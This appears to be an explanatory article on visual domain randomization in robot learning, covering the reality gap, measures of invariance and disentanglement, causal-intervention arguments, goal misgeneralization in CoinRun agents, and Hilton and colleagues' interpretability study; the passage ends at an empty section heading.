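# Visual domain randomization and whether it yields cleaner internal representations

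## Visual domain randomization and what a cleaner representation could mean

Visual domain randomization is a method for training neural networks on computer-generated images. The task stays the same while software randomizes the scene's textures, colours, lighting, background and often camera position. Roboticists developed the method so that they could train a robot's vision in a simulator and then use it on a real machine, and it works well enough to have become routine. Its effect on the network's internal representations is less settled. An obvious guess is that a network trained on thousands of different table-tops learns a cleaner representation, one that encodes the objects and leaves out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. Whether this is right depends a good deal on the meaning of "cleaner", which can refer to at least four properties that don't always occur together.

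A simulated robot can practise around the clock and crash without damage, but a simulator only approximates the world. A policy (here, the network that turns camera images into motor commands) trained in simulation may fail once it meets real glare and a real camera. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a particular policy does in simulation and in reality. Nobody can build a simulator whose physics and images match the world exactly. Randomization aims to produce a policy that tolerates the differences, which can perform equally well in both settings even though the simulator remains inexact.

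Visual domain randomization differs from two techniques with similar names or purposes. Dynamics randomization varies masses, frictions and contact forces instead of appearances, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains. Data augmentation alters existing images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, rather than rendering new scenes.

### What changes, and how often

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomized almost everything in each training image. They varied the number and shape of stray objects on the table, the position and texture of every object there, and the textures of the table, floor, robot and backdrop. They also varied the camera's position, angle and field of view, the number and placement of the lights, and the image noise. They made no attempt at realism. Each texture was a single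 random colour, a gradient between two colours, or a two-colour checker pattern.

An object detector treats each picture separately, so each picture can have its own look. For a policy that acts over time, the look can change during an episode or stay fixed until the next one. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) changed colours and textures at every timestep while the robot arm moved; they also trained agents with one fixed look per episode. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, randomizes lights and materials at each reset of the environment. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) gives each recorded trajectory its own random camera pose.

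Current projects use large libraries of lighting and materials. The viewpoint study used 485 panoramic lighting backgrounds and 437 sets of materials. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, over ranges chosen for breadth with little tuning. The surfaces have also become more plausible. *InstructMove* uses realistic finishes, such as ceramic or brushed metal, where Tobin and colleagues would have used random checks. *RoboRender* (2026) replaces random textures with generated photorealistic video, arguing that ordinary randomized frames look incoherent and match neither real materials nor real light. That description is fair, but domain randomization was founded on the idea that the images need not look real.

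### The founding idea and the first tests

The idea, as Tobin and colleagues put it, is that if the simulated scenes differ enough from one another, reality may look to the network like "just another variation". *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces a version of this idea to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed making evolved robot controllers more robust by completely randomizing every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that has one.

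This is an argument about coverage. If the training scenes vary widely enough, a real scene falls somewhere among them, and a network that handles all of them handles it too. We can't predict from this argument how the network represents a scene internally. It could discard the wall texture, or keep it and learn a suitable response to each kind of wall.

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions using only simulated images, relying on varied scenes to cover real conditions. They built nine virtual hallways and varied the furniture, lighting and wall textures, which included wood, metal, carpet and stone. The network took one colour image and scored a 41 by 41 grid of flight directions. In a real building in Berkeley, the drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions, while a simpler controller had 13 over about the same distance. These flights show that training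 in simulation transferred to a real building, but they don't show how much the randomization contributed, because both controllers had trained on randomized hallways.

Their evidence on that point comes from a side test in which networks had to mark the free space in 620 real images. The network trained on randomized hallways beat networks trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lights, as well as one trained on a realistic scan of one of the two buildings in the test. Sadeghi and Levine concluded that randomization "makes the learned representations invariant to surface appearance". But they had measured only predictions and flights, so their claim about representations is a hypothesis inferred from the network's behaviour. Dai and colleagues measured activations directly three years later.

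Tobin and colleagues followed within months, with a task that needs more precision. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, credit them with introducing the visual version of domain randomization, although the drone work came slightly earlier. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone and a cube, to output the object's position on a table from one webcam image. Because the shapes had random textures in training, a detector could find its target only by shape and size. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The real world was therefore not quite just another variation, and Tobin and colleagues described the detectors as overfitted to the simulator. The detectors were still accurate enough for a robot to pick the target out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts.

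They also removed parts of the training setup one at a time. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene. With 1,000 texturings, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000, so at this scale new appearances helped more than new object positions. Leaving stray objects out of training raised the error from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm when the target stood alone on the real table, but from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm when the real table had stray objects on it. The detectors had little robustness to clutter unless they had trained with similar clutter.

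Larger projects soon followed. He and Xu recount how researchers combined visual and dynamics randomization to make a robot hand turn objects in its fingers. The researchers then automated the randomization, widening the ranges as the policy improved, until the hand could manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube.

### Four meanings of "cleaner"

In a simple example, a camera above a table photographs a red ball, and a network must report how far to the right the ball lies. The ball's position *p* and size *s* vary between images, as does the table's texture *t*, which is either plain or checked. The representation of an image at a given layer of the network is the list of activations of that layer's units.

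Texture is a nuisance factor here because it should not affect the answer. It becomes a spurious feature if it happens to predict the answer in the training data, for example because most balls on checked tables lay to the right. A network that relies on this correlation makes errors when it no longer holds. The weakest meaning of "cleaner" is that the network relies less on spurious features, and this concerns only its answers.

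A representation is invariant to texture if it stays the same when only the texture of the table-top changes. It is disentangled if separate factors of the scene are held in separate parts of the representation, so that someone could read or change each one alone. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in *Representation Learning* (2012), called invariance and disentanglement "related but distinct goals". In their account, an invariant representation loses a nuisance factor such as texture, while a disentangled one keeps it in a separate part. They preferred disentanglement because it is hard to know beforehand which information a later task will need.

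Interpretability is a related property. An interpretable feature is a unit, or a weighted combination of units (a direction), that responds consistently to something a person can name.

A few toy examples show that a representation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose that in the training data, balls tend to lie further right when they are larger or when the table is checked.

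| What the units hold | What the network reports | Answer free of spurious features? | Invariant to texture? | Disentangled? | Any unit with a plain name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* + *t*, *p* − *t* | half the sum, which is *p* | yes | no | no | no |
| *p* + *s*, *p* − *s* | *p* + *s* | no, it uses size | yes | no | no |
| *p*, *s*, *t* | *t* | no, it uses texture | no | yes | yes, all of them |
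| *t*, *p* + *s*, *p* − *s* | *t* | no, it uses texture | no | only texture | yes, *t* |

When the two units hold *p* + *t* and *p* − *t*, both shift whenever the table-top changes, but the final step cancels the shift. The answer is therefore right on every table, even though the representation is neither invariant nor sorted. The network with *p*, *s* and *t* in separate units has a perfectly sorted representation but outputs the wrong entry.

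The pair *p* + *s* and *p* − *s* matters most for judging randomization because it contains no texture information for later layers to use, yet both units mix the ball's position with its size. The network's reliance on size is a separate fault and easy to fix. If the network reported half the sum of the two units, its answer would be right, but the units would be as mixed as before. This kind of mixing is plausible. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied training that makes the representations of altered versions of one image similar. They call what stays fixed across the versions content, and what varies style. They proved that, under their assumptions, such training recovers the content as a block, up to an invertible mapping. Turning *p* and *s* into *p* + *s* and *p* − *s* is an invertible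 mapping, so their result allows position and size to be mixed in this way.

Some of these properties imply others, though the converse doesn't hold in either of the following cases. If a representation is invariant to texture, the network's answer can't depend on texture, because the later layers receive only the representation. If a representation disentangles factors that people can name, it also has interpretable units.

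Interpretability is also the easiest of the four to find by looking hard enough. If one unit computes *p* + *t* and another computes *p* − *t*, adding them cancels the texture, so the representation has a direction for position even though neither unit has a nameable meaning on its own. Any network that answers correctly and ends in a weighted sum has at least a direction for its answer. The interesting claims are therefore about other features. Hilton and colleagues make such a claim in *Understanding RL Vision*, proposing that game-playing networks become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse.

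### How researchers measure each property

Researchers test whether a policy relies on a nuisance factor by changing the scene and counting successes. *VLK* (2026), which presents a system for humanoid robots, tested walking in simulation under altered lighting and camera settings. The policy trained without visual randomization succeeded 41% of the time. Randomizing only the camera raised this to 48%, randomizing only the lighting raised it to 87%, and randomizing both raised it to 90%. Success rates like these show which variations a policy tolerates, which is what a robot's owner cares about, but they cannot show how the policy tolerates them. A network that cancels texture at the last step would pass the same test as one that drops texture at an early layer.

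Researchers test what a representation contains by training a probe, a small model that predicts one factor, such as texture, from the frozen activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe on *p* + *t* and *p* − *t* can recover the texture exactly by subtraction, even though the texture has no effect on the answer.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how complicated a function the probe can fit. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DCI-ES* that a linear probe will probably do badly on raw images, while a powerful one can eventually do well, since the pixels contain all the information. So a linear probe's failure to find the table's texture is weak evidence of invariance. Layer width also affects the result. When Eastwood and colleagues compressed one set of images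 to 10 numbers and to 100 numbers, both versions kept nearly all the information about the scene, but the 100-number version scored 0.90 on their measure of ease of use, against 0.72 for the 10-number version. Probing comparisons between randomized and unrandomized networks should therefore use layers of the same size.

There are many scores for disentanglement. Eastwood and Williams introduced a common one, D, in 2018. It uses probes that predict each factor from all the units, and measures how much each unit contributes to each prediction. Each unit's contributions are scaled to shares that add up to 1 across the factors. The unit's score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, with logarithms to the base of the number of factors, so it is 1 when one factor has the whole share and 0 when all factors have equal shares. D is the average of the unit scores, with more weight for units that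 contribute more.

If the factors are position (*p*) and size (*s*), D is 1 when one unit holds *p* and another holds *s*. A unit with shares of 80% and 20% scores 0.28. If the two units hold *p* + *s* and *p* − *s*, the shares are equal in both and D is 0, the worst possible value, even though a linear probe recovers position and size perfectly. Eastwood and colleagues use this kind of mixture to show that a representation can be easy to read without being disentangled.

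Computing D requires the true value of every factor for thousands of images, which in practice favours simulated or specially recorded scenes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses boosted decision trees as probes, with 10,000 points for fitting and 5,000 for testing. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises the use of entropy in D. It gives a case in which a unit reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, which ought to count as good, yet D is only 0.6. Similarly, with ten factors, a unit that has 80% of its share on one factor and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine scores about 0.59. A middling D can therefore mean either real mixing or small traces of many factors, so the underlying table of shares is worth checking.

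### Two opposite uses of "entangled"

Invariance is measured separately, by how much activations from different visual conditions overlap. Dai and colleagues used such a score and reported that randomization gave their robot-arm agents more "entangled" representations. Here, "entangled" means that the activations overlap more, which is evidence of invariance. Readers could mistake this for a defect, because in the literature on disentanglement the word means that several factors share the same units.

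The score is the soft nearest neighbour loss, an older formula that Frosst, Papernot and Hinton adapted in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019). Each image's activations give one point, which has a class label. The closeness of two points is *e* raised to the power of minus their squared distance divided by a "temperature", a number that sets how much distant points count. Dividing a point's total closeness to the other members of its class by its total closeness to all other points gives the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour belongs to the same class, where nearer points are more likely to be drawn. The score is the negative of the average logarithm of these probabilities. It is near 0 when every point sits among its own class, and it rises as the classes overlap.

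Whether a high score is good depends on the classes. Frosst and colleagues mostly used object categories, which the last layer of a classifier has to keep apart, so a low score is desirable in that layer. Dai and colleagues used test conditions as classes, such as the ordinary scene, the scene with a moved camera, and the scene with added noise. A high score then means that the changed scenes produce much the same activations as the ordinary one.

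Four photographs can illustrate the arithmetic. They show the red ball at two positions on a plain table and at the same two positions on a checked one. The table is the class, the representation is a single number, and the temperature is 1. If texture has a large effect, the plain table might give 0 and 1 and the checked table 10 and 11. Each point's only near neighbour is then the other point from its own table, and the score is practically 0. If texture has no effect, both tables give 0 and 1. Each point then has a closeness of 0.37 to the other point from its own table, 1 to the point for the same position on the other table, and 0.37 to the remaining point. Its own class accounts for 0.37 out of 1.74, or 21%. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that share, 1.55, so it is high when the representation is perfectly invariant to the table.

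A useless network can also score high. If a network gave the same number for all four photographs, it would score 1.10, but that number would carry no information about the ball or the table. So a high score counts in a network's favour only if the network still does its task.

The score also doesn't measure disentanglement. Replacing units that hold *p* and *s* with units that hold *p* + *s* and *p* − *s* multiplies every distance between points by the square root of 2. A change of temperature cancels this scaling, and Frosst and colleagues take the lowest value over all temperatures. The sorted and fully mixed representations therefore get the same entanglement score, even though D is 1 for the sorted one and 0 for the mixed one.

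## How randomizing a cue stops a model from relying on it

Researchers disagree about how randomization affects a network's representation, but they largely agree about why it changes the network's answers. A cue is useful in training only if it helps predict the right answer. If software sets the cue at random, independently of the right answer, the network gains nothing by using it.

### Randomization as an intervention

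Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe this in terms of causal inference. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. A photograph taken in Switzerland is more likely to show a cow in a green pasture than a camel in a desert. The country influences both the animal and the landscape, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other. A classifier trained on such photographs will probably use the landscape as well as the animal, and may fail on a camel in a pasture.

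An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. If someone moved cows and camels to landscapes picked by coin toss, the landscape would carry no information about the animal. This is impractical with real cows, so Ilse and colleagues propose altering the photographs instead, for example by changing their colours at random. The alteration has to produce the picture that the camera would have taken if the background had been different and the animal the same. If *f* is the process that turns a background and an animal into a picture, the condition is

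aug(*f*) = *f*(random background, animal).

They call it intervention-augmentation equivariance. It is hard to guarantee for photographs, because a filter that recolours the sand usually recolours the camel too. It is easier in a simulator, because the program chooses the wall texture before it renders the scene. The program can therefore intervene on the texture directly without changing the objects' shapes.

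Ilse and colleagues read the table-top experiment of Tobin and colleagues in the same way, and suggest that a hidden confounder linked, for example, the lighting to the objects' positions. This example is strange, since a simulator's programmers decide where the lights and objects go and don't have to link them. Colour is a more convincing example. If the target object is always red, the location of the red patch predicts the target's location perfectly. Once every object has a random texture, a red patch could belong to any object.

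Their own test used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious feature. The network must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but 25% of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a network that reads every digit correctly scores only 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test. With random changes of hue and position, the figures were 72.1% and 74.1%, which put the test score within a point of the 75% possible from shape alone.

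### A worked example with two cues

A small regression shows where such numbers come from. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each image has a shape cue, equal to *y* plus noise of variance *a*, and a texture cue, equal to *y* plus noise of variance *b*. In a share *p* of the images, software redraws the texture from an unrelated label, chosen by a fresh coin toss. In the remaining share, *q* = 1 − *p*, texture still follows the true label.

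The model predicts *y* as a weighted sum of the two cues, with the weights that minimise the average squared error. At the minimum, the error that remains is uncorrelated with either cue, which gives two equations:

(1 + *a*) × shape weight + *q* × texture weight = 1

*q* × shape weight + (1 + *b*) × texture weight = *q*

Here 1 + *a* and 1 + *b* are the average squares of the two cues, and *q* is both the average product of the cues and the average product of texture and label. With *D* = (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − *q*², the solution is

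shape weight = (1 + *b* − *q*²) / *D*

texture weight = *qa* / *D*

The texture weight falls as software redraws more textures, and it reaches zero when *q* is zero. It also contains the factor *a*, so the model uses texture only to make up for noise in the shape cue. The table gives the results for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, where texture starts out as a much better cue than shape.

| Share of textures redrawn (*p*) | Shape weight | Texture weight | Squared error on the original images | Squared error if texture becomes unrelated |
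|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 1.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.436 | 0.256 | 0.291 | 0.581 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Full randomization raises the error on the original images from 0.083 to 0.5 because the model gives up a reliable cue. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. If texture becomes unrelated to the label there, the model trained without randomization has an error of 1.611, worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Redrawing half of the textures achieves 93% of the possible improvement in that case, while raising the error on the original images by only half as much as full randomization does.

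Real images give a similar pattern. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with one texture for each kind. They varied how often the texture matched the object, then tested on images in which the two disagreed. In one set of experiments they kept seven image representations frozen and trained only a classifier on top. These are the averages:

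| How often texture matched object in training | Answers that followed the object | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The representations were the same in every row and only the classifier's weights differed, yet its reliance on texture went from almost none to almost complete. A texture weight of zero in the last step is therefore not evidence of what the earlier layers encode. The regression doesn't settle this either, because the units could still change with the texture while the last step cancels the change, as in the red-ball example. Some training objectives penalize a representation for changing with the texture, but ordinary training on randomized images doesn't. Earlier layers may well change when the whole network trains, but the argument from intervention doesn't require them to.

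### What has to vary, and how

For randomization to work as intended, the software must vary the factor that carries the correlation, and must do so independently of the answer. The factor must also be irrelevant to the task.

Making a cue harder to see does not make it independent of the label, so a model can still rely on it. Park and colleagues also trained classifiers on degraded images in which the texture still always matched the object. On images where the two conflicted, these classifiers followed the object in only 5.6% of cases and the texture in 77.3%.

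Independence can also fail by chance when there are too few different appearances. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analyse this for photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. With only a few cameras, some background detail, such as the number of trees, is bound to correlate with the species that appear there. More photographs from the same cameras don't help, because they show the same backgrounds. This may partly explain why Tobin and colleagues' detectors needed so many different texturings.

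The effect may not last. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks on images whose texture matched the label only at chance, the networks followed the object in 30.5% of conflicting images and the texture in 6.8%. They then trained the networks further on images in which texture predicted the label. After one pass through those images, the networks followed the object in 4.7% of conflicting images and the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture every time. A robot policy trained on randomized scenes and then on recordings from one laboratory could lose its robustness in the same way.

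Randomizing a factor that matters to the task destroys useful information. A robot that must pick up the red block, for example, can't learn its task if the blocks' colours are random. The wildlife photographs are less clear-cut, because the exact number of trees is irrelevant but the type of habitat is a real clue to the species. Wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues cut out the animals, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and scored the resulting classifiers on new cameras by averaging accuracy over species, out of 100. The score was 30.2 without pasting, 34.7 with backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had also recorded the same species. Indiscriminate randomization therefore helped, but less than the selective kind. In their linear model, if training randomizes everything that differs between cameras, the error stays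 the same however many cameras there are.

Ilse and colleagues found larger losses on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy was 74.9% with random colour changes but 58.8% with all ten of their alterations combined. Rotation alone severely reduced accuracy. Rotating a picture of a giraffe leaves its label correct, but the network can no longer use the fact that giraffes are usually upright.

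One still has to find the factor that carries the correlation. For linear models with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* that alterations that leave the right answer unchanged reduce the bias from confounding if and only if they disturb the spurious features. Otherwise they do no harm, which is a reason to randomize generously when one is sure that a factor doesn't affect the right answer.

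Ilse and colleagues offer a practical test for choosing which alteration to apply, though it requires images from several sources, each labelled with its source. They train a classifier to recognise an image's source and choose the alteration that lowers its accuracy most. For digits whose rotation angle differed by source, random rotation cut the classifier's accuracy to 65%, while changes of brightness or colour left it above 98%.

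Removing one spurious feature may also increase reliance on another. In the regression, the weight on shape rises from 0.083 to 0.5 as the weight on texture falls, and the same would happen if the first cue were a watermark instead of shape. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports a possible case in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which many training pictures of cartons have a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, and that of a network trained on pictures with altered textures by 52 points. However, the difference is only about six pictures, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. The watermark also lowered the second network's accuracy over all classes by less (17 points, against 27), so this comparison is weak evidence that reliance on the watermark grew.

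### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a video game in which Hilton and colleagues later looked for interpretable features, is a much clearer example of randomizing the wrong factor. In each software-generated level, the character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right with obstacles in between, and the only reward is for the coin (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The game already varies its appearance. According to *Network Randomization* (2019), it draws each level's look at random from 34 backgrounds, 6 floors, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

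In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still picked up 59% of the moved coins, but a baseline agent got 56%, and the trained agent kept running right past the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that such an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was mostly hitting coins by accident.

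Changing textures can't correct this, because the spurious feature is the coin's position, and a new background leaves the coin at the right-hand end. Varying the position does work, even if the coin moves only within a small range or in only a few levels. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents then collected coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and improved more when the share was larger.

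The regression suggests why so little randomization is enough. In the original game, the coin and the right-hand end both mark the reward without error, so *a* = *b* = 0. Without randomization, *D* is then zero and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the agent learns whichever cue is easier. Once *p* is above zero, however small, the only solution is a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the right-hand end. The agent also loses no accuracy by relying only on the coin, because the coin is a perfect cue. In the earlier example, shape was noisy, so texture kept some weight until software had redrawn all of it.

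Real training is less exact. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. Least squares would have stopped relying on the corner at the first exception.

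## The view that varied training produces interpretable features

The best evidence that varied training produces cleaner features comes from networks trained on the video game CoinRun. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues examined one such network and found parts of it that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Networks trained on only 100 levels had far fewer interpretable features. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

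### Why diversity might matter

The levels of abstraction run from colour patterns, through objects, to the overall dynamics of the game. CoinRun's generator mostly rearranges objects, so the hypothesis predicts nameable features for objects and few at the other levels. Hilton and colleagues found this in a network with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The object features were in the third layer. The earlier layers seemed to hold memorized colour patterns, and the later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

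The "only if" half of the hypothesis depends on memorization. An agent trained on the same 100 levels can memorize them. It might learn, for example, that one piece of scenery appears forty steps from the end. A feature used this way need not respond to the same kind of object elsewhere. Once there are too many levels to memorize, the agent does better with a buzzsaw detector that works anywhere. Hilton and colleagues expect features to be interpretable only if they are general in this way.

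They don't claim that the "if" half holds strictly, because diversity can't produce a feature that isn't useful for the task. But they expect it to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

The argument is that diversity makes features general, and that general features are the ones people can name. The first claim is close to the case for domain randomization itself. The second is more doubtful, since people can also name a feature that responds only to one particular wall in one level, even though it isn't general.

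### How Hilton and colleagues found the features

The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel frame of the game and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value function, which estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. Hilton and colleagues looked for the features that affect the value function.

They began with attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the activations of a hidden layer. A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of the output with respect to it. This fails when an effect levels off. Suppose a unit raises the output by the amount of its activation, up to a maximum of 1, and its activation is 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the unit gets no credit, although it raised the output by 1.

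Integrated gradients, the method they chose, uses the average slope as all the layer's activations grow in proportion from zero to their actual values:

credit for a unit = its activation × average slope along the way

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the credit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as it should be. The credits for all the units add up to the difference between the actual output and the output when the whole layer is set to zero.

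Hilton and colleagues computed these credits for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels, where a channel is the output of one filter. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones without negative entries. One lists a few combinations of channels, and the other gives the amount of each combination in each row. The combinations cannot cancel each other because no entry is negative, which tends to make them easier to read as parts. Credits can be negative, so the researchers entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows.

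Finally, they gave each combination a name, such as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle", based on the image patches that activated it most strongly. Most combinations were close to single channels.

Naming the features helped explain some of the network's mistakes. At one point the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. But the features were not fully disentangled, since the coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the frame, which the game draws when the agent is moving right at full speed.

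### Removing the buzzsaw detector

A name chosen for a feature by looking at image patches may be wrong, or right but irrelevant to what the agent does. Hilton and colleagues tested two of their names by changing the next layer's weights so that it no longer received any signal along the feature's direction. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents failed, by cause.

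| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often but was no worse at anything else, so it had been using the feature to detect buzzsaws. The second edit was slightly less precise, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

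Besides the buzzsaw feature, the network must have had ways to detect buzzsaws that the method missed. When the researchers left the network intact but made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one. Removing the feature caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeated editing didn't raise this share much above 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

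### From 100 levels to 100,000

Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers separately rated eight features of each network. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same kind of object and if its effect on the value function made sense. Each rating below is an average over the four pairs of network and rater for that number of levels.

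| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

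All the networks, including the narrowly trained ones, completed more than 99% of their training levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly towards the end of a level, as if the network had memorized the number of steps left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The dip after 100 levels is probably noise. One researcher gave one of the 100-level networks 53%, while the other gave it 9%. Without the first researcher's scores for that network, the averages for the first three rows are 9%, 10% and 15%. The rise from there to about 84% is much larger than any disagreement between the researchers.

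Hilton and colleagues suggest that diversity leads to interpretable features by way of generalization. Generalization and interpretability both rose overall, but at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the networks became clearly better at unseen levels while their features stayed about as hard to interpret. Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, completion rose by only 9 points while the interpretability ratings rose by 50. Perhaps avoiding the last few failures takes a very accurate buzzsaw detector. Since the experiment varied only the number of levels, it can't separate an effect of generalization from a direct effect of diversity.

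The ratings have known flaws. The raters didn't see the number of levels, but they could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value function. They also stopped rating when the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The rating also conflates two of the meanings of "cleaner". Raters marked a feature down if it made background objects matter to the value function. A feature that reliably detected one bush could therefore lose marks as spurious, even though it was easy to name. Some of the rise in the table may be due to the networks no longer relying on scenery, which is a benefit but not the same as becoming easier to interpret.

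A nameable feature also doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues the intended goal. Hilton and colleagues' network had a coin feature, yet the agents that Langosco and colleagues later trained on such levels generally ignored the coin when it was moved. Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying ambiguity. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so if the value function should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The regression with two perfect cues was ambiguous in the same way. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, proposes using the CoinRun methods to predict such failures.

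### Randomizing appearance instead of layout

The main limitation of this evidence for visual domain randomization is that the number of training levels in CoinRun mostly determines how many layouts an agent sees, rather than how much visual variety. The game varies its backgrounds and characters, but it draws them from a small fixed set, and Hilton and colleagues count only a handful of visual patterns in it.

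Hilton and colleagues randomized the appearance of the game CoinRun to try to improve feature visualization, a technique that starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. On networks trained on ImageNet, it often produces recognisable textures and parts of objects, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suspected that a lack of low-level diversity was the cause, so they retrained the network on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites (the small pictures that make up the objects), and also tried adding noise to the images. Neither change had any noticeable effect on the visualizations.

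Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. Even with generated sprites, an agent can succeed by using shortcuts, such as recognizing an object from a small configuration of pixels. They concluded that diversity may need to be judged by the demands of the task. On this view, random textures change a network's features only if they remove a shortcut the network would otherwise use. This fits the argument from intervention and suggests that the table-top detectors of Tobin and colleagues were a better place to look for interpretable features, because they had to find their targets by shape and size.

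The explanation is plausible, but it came after the failed attempt and makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Without a separate measure of task difficulty, one could excuse any failure by saying the task was too easy.

The failed attempt is also weak evidence against the hypothesis. Feature visualization produced clouds of colour for the original network too, even though image patches and attribution had revealed nameable features in it. Feature visualization is therefore a poor gauge of interpretability in this game. Ratings for the network trained on generated sprites would have been a more direct test, but Hilton and colleagues didn't report any.

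### Later evidence from photographs

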